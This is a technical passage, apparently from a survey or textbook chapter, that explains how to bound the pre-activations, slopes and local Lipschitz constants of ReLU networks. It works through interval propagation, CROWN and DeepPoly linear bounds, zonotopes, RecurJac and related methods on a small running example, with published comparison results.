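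Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, build on a method called ECLipsE that they introduced in 2024 and that passes more than a single number from layer to layer. In the first layer, the slope inequalities with multipliers Λ say that eᵀΛe ≤ eᵀΛWd. The right-hand side is at most ¼·‖WᵀΛe‖² + ‖d‖², because a product of two numbers is never more than a quarter of one square plus the other. Moving the first term to the left gives

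eᵀMe ≤ ‖d‖², with M = Λ − ¼·ΛWWᵀΛ.

If M is positive definite, this confines the output difference e to an ellipsoid. Unlike a single norm, an ellipsoid records that some directions can grow more than others. The next layer starts from this ellipsoid instead of the ball of input changes, which gives the recursion

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ · ΛᵢWᵢ · (Mᵢ₋₁)⁻¹ · WᵢᵀΛᵢ, with M₀ = I.

After the last hidden layer, the squared Lipschitz bound is the largest eigenvalue of W·M⁻¹·Wᵀ, where W is the output weight matrix and M is the matrix of the latest ellipsoid. Xu and Sivaranjani call M a messenger matrix.

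For given multipliers, this chain of small conditions is equivalent to the one large matrix inequality, so the decomposition itself loses nothing. The loss comes from choosing each layer's multipliers before the later ones are known. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program per layer that involves the weights of that layer and the next, so the total cost grows in proportion to the depth. A faster variant sets all of a layer's multipliers to the same number,

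λ = 2 / (largest eigenvalue of Wᵢ · (Mᵢ₋₁)⁻¹ · Wᵢᵀ),

and needs no solver. The formula does not involve the next layer's weights, and this can cost some tightness. For the absolute value it gives λ = 1 and a bound of √2 = 1.41. That lies between the product, 2, and the exact constant, 1, which the small program approaches by pushing λ towards 2.

On the MNIST network for which rescaling had lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94, Kuang and colleagues obtained a bound of 17.88 with ECLipsE in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved more than half of that improvement in about a tenth of the time. When they trained the network with an adaptive optimizer, the two methods gave nearly equal bounds. One network is too little evidence to prefer either method, but the rescaled product is quick enough to try first.

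ECLipsE-Gen-Local restricts the inputs to a ball, which lets it use the biases. At each layer, the messenger matrix yields a Lipschitz bound for each pre-activation. The pre-activation's value at the centre, plus or minus this bound times the radius, gives a range that holds throughout the ball. The ReLU's slope is 1 if this range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. A neuron whose pre-activation provably keeps one sign is *stable*. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope ranges never loosen the bound from the full matrix inequality.

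The running network is small enough to follow this by hand. The ball of radius √0.5 ≈ 0.71 around (1, 0.5) just encloses the box from the earlier example. Both rows of W1 have length √2, so the first two pre-activations vary by at most √2 · 0.71 = 1:

- z1 lies in 1.5 ± 1, so the first neuron is always on.
- z2 lies in 0.5 ± 1, so the second neuron may be on or off.

Treating both slopes as anything from 0 to 1, as the fast variant does, gives λ = 1 and M = ½·I. The bound for each second-layer pre-activation is then 2, and 2 · 0.71 = 1.41:

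- z3 lies in 1.5 ± 1.41, so the third neuron is always on.
- z4 lies in −1.5 ± 1.41, so the fourth neuron is always off.

The second layer is now affine, so the method merges it with the output layer into the row (1, −1). The final bound is √(2 · 2) = 2, which improves on the global bound of 2.83. It equals the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant over the ball, where the steepest gradient is (0, 2). Converting it to the largest-coordinate norm gives a bound of 2√2 = 2.83 over the box. The global product gives 4 in that norm, and the true local constant is 2.

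Xu and Sivaranjani also guard against solver errors. After each small program is solved, their code checks whether the returned multipliers satisfy the matrix inequality. If they do not, the code tries a simpler variant for that layer and, if that also fails, uses the closed formula, which needs no solver. Stable neurons make this check more necessary because the program sets no upper limit on their multipliers, and a solver may return enormous values that cause numerical errors in later layers. The code therefore leaves these neurons out of the program and gives them multipliers similar in size to the others.

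Their tests include random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, and they report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. As the ball shrinks, more neurons become stable and the bound tightens. In their experiments, it approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. In a large ball, most pre-activation ranges include zero, so few slopes are fixed and the bound is only slightly tighter than a global one.

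## Bounding each neuron's input over a region

A neuron is *stable* if its pre-activation provably keeps one sign throughout the region, so it contributes the same slope, either 0 or 1, to every gradient there. All other neurons are *unstable*. Their slopes could be anything from 0 to 1, so a Lipschitz bound has to allow for the worst case. Shi and colleagues therefore compute lower and upper bounds on every pre-activation before they bound any gradient.

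A neuron can be unstable because it switches inside the region, or only because the bounds on its pre-activation are too loose to rule this out. In the box around (1, 0.5), only neuron 2 of the running network switches. A method that can prove this leaves one slope uncertain instead of four.

### Passing intervals forward

Interval bound propagation carries two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper bound, from the input towards the output. Suppose the inputs of a layer with weights W and biases b lie between l and u. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for the layer's pre-activations as

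lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ does the same for the negative weights. A positive weight contributes least when its input is smallest, and a negative weight contributes least when its input is largest. The ReLU step is simpler. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

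In the running network, x1 lies in [0.5, 1.5] and x2 in [0, 1]. The first layer gives:

- z1 = x1 + x2 lies in [0.5, 2.5], so neuron 1 is stable and always on.
- z2 = x1 − x2 lies in [0.5 − 1, 1.5 − 0] = [−0.5, 1.5], so neuron 2 is unstable.

Both intervals are exact, because each input occurs only once in each sum. After the ReLUs, the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 lie in [0.5, 2.5] and [0, 1.5]. The second layer subtracts them for z3 and adds them for z4:

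- z3 lies in [0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5, 2.5 − 0 + 0.5] = [−0.5, 3].
- z4 lies in [0.5 + 0 − 3.5, 2.5 + 1.5 − 3.5] = [−3, 0.5].

Both intervals contain zero, so neurons 3 and 4 count as unstable, even though z3 is at least 0.5 and z4 is at most −0.5 everywhere in the box.

The bound of −0.5 for z3 comes from setting neuron 1's output to 0.5 and neuron 2's to 1.5. Neuron 1 outputs 0.5 only at the corner (0.5, 0), and neuron 2 outputs 1.5 only at the corner (1.5, 0), so no input produces both values. An interval gives the range of a neuron's output but not which inputs produce which values, so the next layer's bound combines extremes that never occur together.

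Vorobyov and Ilyushin isolate this loss in an example that uses the same matrix as W1. Let y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, where x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1. The sum y1 + y2 equals 2·x1, so it lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic bounds y1 and y2 separately by [−2, 2], so it bounds their sum by [−4, 4], which is twice as wide as the true range.

The loss can recur at every layer. In an affine layer, the width of each output interval is the sum of the input widths, weighted by the absolute values of the weights. If the ReLUs did not narrow any intervals, the widths in the running network would therefore grow by the product of the row sums, 2 · 2 · 2 = 8, which is the same factor as in the product of norms. The ReLUs cut off the negative parts of the intervals, and the resulting output interval is [0, 3.5]. Its width is 3.5 instead of 8, but the true range is [0.5, 2.5], which has width 2.

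### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by bounding each neuron with linear functions of earlier values instead of fixed numbers. It only needs to approximate unstable ReLUs, because affine layers are already linear and so are stable ReLUs, whose output is either always z or always 0 over the region.

Suppose its input z lies in [l, u], with l below zero and u above. The graph of the ReLU over this interval is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The straight line between its two ends,

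u · (z − l) / (u − l),

never lies below the graph, because the graph bends upwards. From below, any line α·z with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. For positive z, α·z is at most z because α is at most 1. For negative z, α·z is at most 0 because α is not negative.

The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, 0 and z, enclose a triangle, so this convex relaxation is called the triangle relaxation. For neuron 2, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the upper line is 0.75·z2 + 0.375. The gap between this line and the ReLU is widest at z2 = 0, where it is 0.375. The gap shrinks to zero as l or u approaches zero, so tighter bounds on a pre-activation also give a tighter approximation of its ReLU.

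### Substituting back to the input

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned such lines into bounds for whole networks with a method called CROWN. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) presented in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, performs an equivalent analysis. Both start from the quantity to be bounded and replace each neuron with one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the input remains. For a lower bound on z3, the steps are:

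1. Write z3 in terms of the ReLU outputs h1 and h2 of the first layer: z3 = h1 − h2 + 0.5.
2. Replace the ReLU outputs. Neuron 1 is stable, so h1 = z1. The output h2 has a negative coefficient, so z3 is smallest when h2 is largest, and a lower bound on z3 needs the *upper* line of neuron 2. This gives z3 ≥ z1 − 0.75·z2 + 0.125.
3. Replace z1 with x1 + x2 and z2 with x1 − x2. This gives z3 ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 0.125.
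4. Take the minimum over the box. Both coefficients are positive, so it lies at (0.5, 0) and equals 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25.

Neuron 3 is therefore stable and always on. The gain over intervals comes from step 3, where most of the x1 in z1 cancels against the x1 in z2 before anyone inserts a number. For z4 = h1 + h2 − 3.5, an upper bound again uses the upper line of neuron 2:

z4 ≤ z1 + 0.75·z2 + 0.375 − 3.5 = 1.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 − 3.125.

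The maximum, at (1.5, 1), is −0.25, so neuron 4 is always off.

The opposite ends of the two ranges use the lower line of neuron 2 and equal 3 − 0.5·α for z3 and −3 + 0.5·α for z4. DeepPoly picks the slope, 0 or 1, that gives the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. The area is ½·u·(u − l) for slope 0 and ½·(−l)·(u − l) for slope 1. Here the areas are 1.5 and 0.5, so DeepPoly uses slope 1, which gives 2.5 and −2.5. Neuron 3 is always on and neuron 4 is always off, so the output equals z3 and has the same bounds.

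| Quantity | True range | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |
| z2 | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| z3 | [0.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 3] | [0.25, 2.5] |
| z4 | [−2.5, −0.5] | [−3, 0.5] | [−2.5, −0.25] |
| f(x) | [0.5, 2.5] | [0, 3.5] | [0.25, 2.5] |

The remaining error comes from the upper line for neuron 2. At (0.5, 0), the neuron outputs 0.5, while the line allows 0.75. The lower bound on z3 is below the true minimum by exactly this difference, 0.25.

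The last row proves that the output stays below 5 without using a Lipschitz bound. But a range for the output does not limit its steepness, since a function can rise and fall steeply within a narrow range. The useful result for a Lipschitz bound is the sign of each hidden pre-activation.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the general rule for one layer. A lower bound on a weighted sum of ReLU outputs uses each ReLU's lower line where its weight is positive and its upper line where its weight is negative. An upper bound does the reverse. Multiplying the resulting coefficients by the layer's weight matrix expresses the bound in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and the same rule then applies to that layer.

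Substitution works for any linear combination of the outputs, and bounding the combination directly can give a tighter result than bounding each output separately. Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a small network by trying to prove that one output, p, always exceeds another, q. DeepPoly bounds p in [1, 5.5] and q in [0, 2], but these intervals overlap, so they don't prove this. In the network's last layer, p = h + k + 1 and q = k, where h and k are ReLU outputs. The difference is h + 1, which is at least 1, so p always exceeds q. Classification margins are also differences between outputs. Luna, a bound propagation program that LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, routinely bounds such differences directly by appending them to the network as one more affine layer.

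Relaxing an unstable ReLU requires bounds on its input, so those bounds must be computed first. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, describe bounding a layer's pre-activations over the region, relaxing its ReLUs, and then moving on to the next layer. Each new layer needs its own substitution back to the input. Luna reduces this work by first running intervals through the whole network, then computing linear bounds only for the neurons that the intervals left unstable.

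A variant that takes less computation uses interval bounds for all hidden neurons and substitutes back only once, from the output. On the running network, it draws lines for neurons 3 and 4 over [−0.5, 3] and [−3, 0.5]. The upper bound on the output is then about 2.93, between the 3.5 from intervals alone and the exact 2.5. The shortcut loosens a local Lipschitz bound more than one would expect from these output bounds, because it leaves neurons 3 and 4 unstable.

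### Regions other than boxes

The shape of the input region is used only when the substitution reaches the input. For a box with centre c and radius r, the minimum of a linear function a·x + b is a·c + b minus r times the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. Zhang and colleagues give the same formula for other norms, with the dual norm of a in place of the sum. FOCUSBRANCH covers regions in which a limited number of pixels may change by any amount, and its final step adds up the largest contributions that this many pixels can make.

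Linear bounds suit boxes better than Euclidean balls, because the ReLU lines inside the network have to hold over a box of pre-activations in either case. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The lines then have to allow for many combinations of pre-activations that no input in the ball produces. Their method tracks the stretched and rotated ball that a weight matrix produces, and uses it together with the box. On five image classifiers not trained for a small Lipschitz constant, it raised the share of verified inputs by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

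### Why the bounds are valid

The proof shows by induction over the layers that, for every input in the region, every pre-activation lies within its computed bounds.

The claim holds for the first layer because its pre-activations are affine functions of the input, and the program computes their exact minimum and maximum over the region.

Now suppose the bounds hold for all layers before layer k, and take any input x in the region. With intervals, each term of a weighted sum is at least its weight times one end of the interval: the lower end if the weight is nonnegative, the upper end if it is negative. The sum is therefore at least the computed lower bound. The upper bound works the same way, with the ends swapped.

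With linear bounds, the pre-activation of every earlier ReLU at x lies in its interval [l, u] by assumption. The two lines enclose the ReLU on [l, u], so they enclose its output at x. Multiplying an inequality by a negative weight reverses its direction, so the rule switches to the other line when the weight is negative. Each substitution therefore gives a true inequality. After the last substitution, the pre-activation at x is at least a linear function of x, and the computed lower bound is the minimum of that function over the region. The upper bound follows in the same way, so the claim holds for layer k and, by induction, for all layers.

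The argument holds as long as every earlier interval is valid, even if none of them is tight. A program can therefore use interval arithmetic in one layer and linear bounds in another. If it has two valid intervals for the same neuron, it can keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

If one interval is too narrow, every bound that relies on it loses its proof, although some of those bounds may still be correct. Suppose someone estimated from samples that z2 lies in [−0.5, 1], when it can in fact reach 1.5. The "upper" line for that interval is ⅔·(z2 + 0.5), which equals 1.33 at z2 = 1.5, below the ReLU's output of 1.5.

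*TorchLean* (2026) implements bound propagation for small networks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The induction assumes exact arithmetic, so a program that computes with rounded numbers also has to round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up.

### Tuning the lower slopes

The proof works for every lower slope between 0 and 1, so the slopes are free parameters. The α-CROWN method starts with slopes set by a simple rule, then improves them by gradient ascent for a lower bound or gradient descent for an upper bound. The lower slopes also affect upper bounds, because an upper bound uses the lower line wherever the weight is negative, as in the bound 3 − 0.5·α on z3.

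A slope between 0 and 1 sometimes gives the best bound. For example, a network with a skip connection can compute ReLU(z) − z/2 for z between −1 and 1. This equals |z|/2, so its minimum is 0. Replacing ReLU(z) with the lower line α·z gives (α − 0.5)·z, whose minimum is −|α − 0.5|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −0.5. If the ascent starts at slope 0 and moves to 0.3 and then to 0.5, the bound rises from −0.5 to −0.2 and then to 0, the exact minimum.

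All three numbers are valid lower bounds, so a program could stop after any step, just as it could stop at any feasible point of LipSDP. In a deep network, the search over slopes is not convex, and LeCates and Wu note that programs solve it with projected gradient descent. The search may therefore settle on suboptimal slopes, which loosens the bound but leaves it valid.

"Projected" means that after every step, the program moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. This is essential for soundness. For example, the minimum of ReLU(z) − 1.2·z over the same interval is −0.2, but a lower line of slope 1.2 would cancel the −1.2·z term and give a false lower bound of 0.

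Each bound can have its own slopes, since slopes that raise one lower bound may worsen another. Luna keeps separate sets of slopes for lower and upper bounds. It creates tunable slopes only for unstable neurons, because a stable ReLU's slope is fixed at exactly 1 or 0.

### Zonotopes and linear programs

Zonotope methods also keep the dependence on the input, but they need only one forward pass through the network. They write each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. In the running network, x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2, so z1 = 1.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and z2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2. When a later layer combines z1 and z2, shared noise terms can cancel. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, which applies this idea to fully connected and convolutional networks and accounts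 for rounding errors.

At an unstable ReLU, the standard zonotope rule adds one new noise term for the approximation error, which amounts to bounding the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). For neuron 2 the slope is 0.75, which puts z3 in [0.25, 2.625] and z4 in [−2.625, −0.25]. Neurons 3 and 4 are still stable, but the outer ends of their input intervals are slightly looser than with a lower slope of 1. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, also used parallel lines. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the lower slope freely increased certified radii by up to 26%.

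Linear programming keeps the whole triangle by imposing both lower lines and the upper line for each unstable neuron. A solver then finds the smallest or largest pre-activation value that satisfies all these constraints. Substitution can't easily keep both lower lines, because each replacement could then double the number of expressions. Singh and colleagues restrict DeepPoly to one lower line to avoid this growth.

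With the same hidden-layer bounds, no choice of slopes can give tighter bounds than the linear program. On the running network, both methods give [0.25, 2.5] for z3. However, linear programming requires running a solver for every bound of every unstable neuron. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that bound propagation with tuned slopes gives bounds competitive with linear programming and still runs efficiently on GPUs. Chiu and colleagues say that such bound propagation scales to millions of neurons, whereas semidefinite relaxations of the same problem remain impractical above about ten thousand.

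### Current programs and the networks they handle

Bound propagation suits GPUs because it consists almost entirely of matrix products. According to Li and colleagues, the computation needed for one backward substitution is comparable to that for a gradient. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of subregions at once when it splits a difficult region. It accepts any network whose operations it has linear bounds for. Besides ReLU and convolution, these operations include multiplication, division, sine, sigmoid, GELU and softmax, so the verifier can also handle transformers and networks that control physical systems. It can also add the gradient computation to the same graph and bound the gradient, which is the next step toward a Lipschitz bound.

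At the 2026 verification competition, the teams behind ten of the thirteen tools chose machines with a GPU. α,β-CROWN came first, according to Ladner and colleagues. The runner-up, vibecheck, combines tuned ReLU slopes with zonotopes and other techniques, and PyRAT, in third place, relies on zonotopes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searched for counterexamples and then ran CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It came ninth, ahead of four tools, so plain bound propagation is a reasonable first attempt.

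The competition's test networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and include convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. Teams proposed these networks as tests, so a network's inclusion does not mean the tools could prove anything about it.

Luna supports fewer operations, mainly fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalization, ReLU, sigmoid and skip connections. It is written in C++, so developers can build it into verifiers that do not use Python. On the 2025 competition benchmarks that it supports, LeCates and Wu found that Luna computed bounds at least comparable to those of auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind α,β-CROWN, in less time overall.

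GPU memory limits the size of the networks that can be bounded. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes. Bounding it for a batch of 2,048 inputs took about 27 gigabytes on one GPU. Splitting the weights and the bound computation between two GPUs halved the memory used on each, but in deeper networks their implementation then had to fall back on intervals for some hidden neurons. On digit classifiers with layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds matched those from a single GPU for two layers, but were looser by up to 5.6 for four layers and by up to 792 for six. All of these bounds were sound, but a bound that is too loose by hundreds is unlikely to certify anything.

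The alternative divides only the stored weights across GPUs and reassembles each matrix just before use. It produced exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. When α,β-CROWN also splits the problem into cases, the tuned slopes take up most of the memory, so dividing the weights helps less.

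## Bounding the slopes over the region

Once every pre-activation has a proved range, what remains is to bound how steep the whole network can be. The theorem of Jordan and Dimakis turns such a bound into a Lipschitz bound. In symbols, for a network f and a region X,

L(f, X) = the supremum of ‖G‖ over every G in the Clarke Jacobian of f at some point of X,

where ‖G‖ is the operator norm, which for the running network and the largest-coordinate norm is the sum of the absolute values of the two slopes.

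Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem for open regions. It also applies to a closed box, because the network is continuous and any two points on the boundary are limits of points inside, but the region must be convex, as boxes and balls are. For example, the function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below −1 and above 1, and rises from 0 to 2 in between. If the region consists only of the two flat parts, every slope in it is 0, but the outputs on the two parts differ by 2.

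### Why kinks do no harm to an upper bound

The chain rule writes the gradient of the running network as a product,

W3 · D2 · W2 · D1 · W1,

where W3 = (1, 1) is the output row. The diagonal matrix D1 holds the slopes δ1 and δ2 of the first two neurons, and D2 holds δ3 and δ4. Each slope is 1 where the neuron is on and 0 where it is off. At a pre-activation of exactly zero, the ReLU has a kink, and its Clarke set is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

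The chain rule can give wrong answers at such points. If we write the function x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the chain rule gives the slope δ1 + δ2. At x = 0 both neurons are at their kinks, so this sum could be anything from 0 to 2, although the true slope is 1. PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so it would return 0. Jordan and Dimakis give a similar example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which PyTorch returns 2 instead of 1.

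An upper bound avoids the problem by allowing every value from 0 to 1. The resulting set of products contains the true slopes and possibly some others, which can only raise the maximum. For the function x, whose slope is 1, the maximum is 2, so the bound is sound but loose.

It is possible to prove this without mentioning gradients. Take any two inputs x and y in the region. When a pre-activation changes, the ReLU's output changes by δ times as much, for some δ between 0 and 1. If both pre-activations are positive, δ is 1, and if both are negative, δ is 0. Applying this to every neuron, layer by layer, gives

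f(y) − f(x) = W3 · D2 · W2 · D1 · W1 · (y − x)

exactly, for some choice of the factors. The output therefore changes by at most the largest norm among these products times the size of the input change. Kinks play no part in this argument, and the region doesn't even have to be convex. The only requirement is that the pre-activation bounds hold at both inputs.

Kinks matter when computing the exact constant. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the chain rule's set equals the Clarke Jacobian if the network is in *general position*. This means that with d inputs, the zero sets of any k different pre-activations intersect only in pieces of dimension d − k. With a single input, no two pre-activations can be zero at the same point, so the network for the function x violates the condition at 0.

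Networks that are not in general position have measure zero among all possible weights. A small change to ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, shows why. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.01 − x), both neurons are on between 0 and 0.01, so the slope there is 2. The output changes by at most 0.01 anywhere, but the Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to 2, which is the value the chain rule already gave for the original network.

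*MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) bounds the constant from above using the chain rule's products, and from below using the products for activation patterns that occur in the region. For the function x, the upper bound is 2 and the lower bound is 1.

### Intervals for the slopes

The product is easiest to bound from the output backwards. For a network with weight matrices W1 to WK, let J_i be the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs of layer i. Then

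J_K = W_K and J_i = J_(i+1) · D_i · W_i,

and J_1 is the Jacobian of the whole network. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, follows the same recursion with a known number in every diagonal place. Here some of those places hold only "between 0 and 1".

Interval arithmetic can also bound the slopes. If a slope lies in [L, U], multiplying it by an unknown factor between 0 and 1 gives a number in [min(L, 0), max(U, 0)]. The weights then combine these intervals by the same rule as for pre-activations in the forward direction.

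With interval bounds on the pre-activations, neurons 2, 3 and 4 of the running network are unstable over the box. The backward pass gives:

1. The slope with respect to neuron 1's output is δ3 + δ4, which lies in [0, 2]. For neuron 2's output it is δ4 − δ3, which lies in [−1, 1].
2. Neuron 1 is always on, so its interval stays [0, 2]. Neuron 2 may be on or off, and its interval stays [−1, 1] because it already contains 0.
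3. The slope in x1 is the sum of the two, and the slope in x2 is their difference. Both lie in [−1, 3].

The largest absolute values are both 3, so the Lipschitz bound is 6, while the true local constant is 2. The worst choice of the unknown factors, which turns every neuron on, gives 4, so treating stable neurons as unstable raises the bound from 2 to 4. Interval arithmetic raises it from 4 to 6 because it combines δ3 + δ4 = 2 with δ4 − δ3 = 1, and no factors between 0 and 1 satisfy both.

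Linear bounds on the pre-activations prove that neuron 3 is always on and neuron 4 is always off. The slopes with respect to the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 are then exactly 1 and −1. Only δ2 is unknown, so the slope in x1 is 1 − δ2, which lies in [0, 1], and the slope in x2 is 1 + δ2, which lies in [1, 2]. Adding the largest values gives a bound of 3, half the previous one, even though the slopes are still bounded with interval arithmetic.

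The local bound of 6 is looser than the global bound of 4 that the product of the Euclidean norms gives after conversion. A local bound is not always tighter than a global one, so a program should compute both and keep the smaller. Here the program needs the smaller bound to certify that the output stays below 4, since it gives 1.5 + 0.5 · 4 = 3.5, while the larger gives 1.5 + 0.5 · 6 = 4.5.

### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

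Fast-Lip, a method from 2018, bounds the Jacobian of ReLU networks layer by layer. With one hidden layer, each slope is a sum in which every unknown factor occurs once. The sum reaches its maximum over all choices of these factors when they are 1 for the unstable neurons whose terms are positive and 0 for those whose terms are negative. With more layers, the slopes that enter the next step are intervals, and the bounds loosen quickly. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) reports that Fast-Lip gave non-trivial robustness results only for networks with fewer than four layers.

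RecurJac can delay the use of intervals because a factor's worst value is often known even when its true value is not. If a slope can't be negative and the weight below it is positive, the factor between them should be 1 for an upper bound and 0 for a lower bound. With the factor fixed, the program can multiply the weight matrices on either side of it into one. That leaves a network with one fewer layer, to which the same step applies again.

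A small network shows the gain:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 5) + ReLU(5 − x) − 9), for x between −1 and 1.

Both inner neurons are on, and the output is always 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the outer pre-activation within [−1, 3], so the outer neuron counts as unstable and its slope δ is unknown. The slope in x is δ · 1 + δ · (−1). A layer-by-layer method replaces δ with [0, 1] before it reaches x, so it gets [−1, 1]. RecurJac merges the weights first, obtains δ · (1 − 1), and returns the exact slope, 0.

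When a slope's range includes both positive and negative values, the worst factor is unknown, so RecurJac uses an interval instead. In the running network, this happens at neuron 2 in the first calculation, so merging weights does not help and the bound stays at 6.

Zhang and colleagues found that RecurJac's local constants were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than those from a method without the recursion. The recursion multiplies the running time by at most the number of layers. They also tried running the recursion forwards from the input, which gave slightly tighter bounds because the pre-activation ranges are narrowest in the early layers. But the forward version has to run once per input instead of once per output, so a classifier with hundreds of pixels and ten classes needs hundreds of runs instead of ten.

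### Lines around an uncertain product

Shi and colleagues replaced the remaining intervals with lines. Let J be a slope known to lie in [L, U], with L below zero and U above, and let δ be the unknown factor of an unstable neuron. For a given J, the product J·δ lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). The upper limit is the ReLU function applied to J, and the lower limit is the same graph turned upside down and back to front. The relaxation that CROWN uses for a ReLU's output therefore works for its slope as well:

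upper line: U · (J − L) / (U − L)

lower line: −L · (J − U) / (U − L)

The upper line runs from 0 at J = L to U at J = U, and the lower line runs from L to 0 over the same range. An interval bound would allow any value from L to U at every J. The two lines enclose exactly half the area of the interval bound, and they keep the dependence on J, so later steps can cancel terms.

If J cannot change sign, the product lies between 0 and J. Both limits are already linear, so no approximation is needed beyond the factor's own uncertainty. For a stable neuron, the product is exactly 0 or J. RecurJac uses an interval even for a stable neuron if the sign of J is uncertain, which loses this linear relation.

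Shi and colleagues proved that no other valid line is tighter at any point between L and U. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at J = L, where δ could be 0, and at least U at J = U, where δ could be 1. A straight line that is at least as high as another at both ends of an interval is at least as high everywhere in between. The same argument works for the lower line. Unlike the lower slopes in the forward pass, these lines have no parameters to tune.

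The theorem applies to one product at a time and doesn't make the final bound exact. It assumes the factors can vary independently, although the same input determines all of them.

The last step is to add the absolute values of the slopes. RecurJac takes the larger of |L| and |U| for each slope. Shi and colleagues use another straight line, through (L, |L|) and (U, |U|), with slope (|U| − |L|) / (U − L). The absolute value is convex, so it never rises above this line between L and U. They need only an upper line because the goal is an upper bound on the sum.

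### The running network with lines

With the looser, interval-based pre-activation bounds, neurons 2, 3 and 4 are still unstable. The slopes with respect to the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 are g1 = δ3 + δ4 and g2 = δ4 − δ3.

1. Since g2 lies in [−1, 1], the product δ2·g2 lies between 0.5·g2 − 0.5 and 0.5·g2 + 0.5.
2. The slope in x1 is g1 + δ2·g2, which is at most g1 + 0.5·g2 + 0.5. In terms of the factors, this is 0.5·δ3 + 1.5·δ4 + 0.5, so it is at most 2.5. The lower line gives at least −0.5, and the slope in x2 has the same range.
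3. On [−0.5, 2.5], the line above the absolute value has slope 2/3 and intercept 5/6. The sum of the two absolute values is therefore at most ⅔ times the sum of the slopes, plus 5/3.
4. The slopes are g1 + δ2·g2 and g1 − δ2·g2. Their sum is 2·g1, which is at most 4, so the bound is 8/3 + 5/3 = 13/3, or about 4.33.

With linear pre-activation bounds, the slopes lie in [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Neither slope can be negative, so the linear upper bound on each absolute value is the slope itself. These bounds add up to (1 − δ2) + (1 + δ2) = 2, which is the exact local Lipschitz constant.

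| Pre-activation bounds | Slope bounds | Range of each slope | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | [−1, 3] and [−1, 3] | 6 |
| Intervals | Lines | [−0.5, 2.5] and [−0.5, 2.5] | 4.33 |
| Linear | Intervals | [0, 1] and [1, 2] | 3 |
| Linear | Lines | [0, 1] and [1, 2] | 2 |

The last two rows have the same slope ranges, and those ranges are exact. Their bounds differ because intervals add the largest value of each slope, while lines bound the sum of the slopes. The two largest values never occur at the same point, since the slope in x1 is 1 only where neuron 2 is off and the slope in x2 is 2 only where it is on.

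On this network, better pre-activation bounds helped more than better slope bounds. This is plausible for other networks too, because proving a neuron stable removes an unknown factor altogether, but a four-neuron example isn't enough to establish it.

### Published results without splitting

Shi and colleagues tested their method in 2022, using the largest-coordinate norm. Splitting the problem into cases could tighten their results further, but the numbers here are without splitting. In a small network with 16 inputs and layers of 64 neurons, the size of the region affects the results. For the two smaller boxes, an exact but slow method found the true constant within the time limit.

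| Radius of the box | True constant | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 |
| 0.1 | not found in 1,000 seconds | 20.25 | 17.45 |
| 0.2 | not found in 1,000 seconds | 65.28 | 40.34 |

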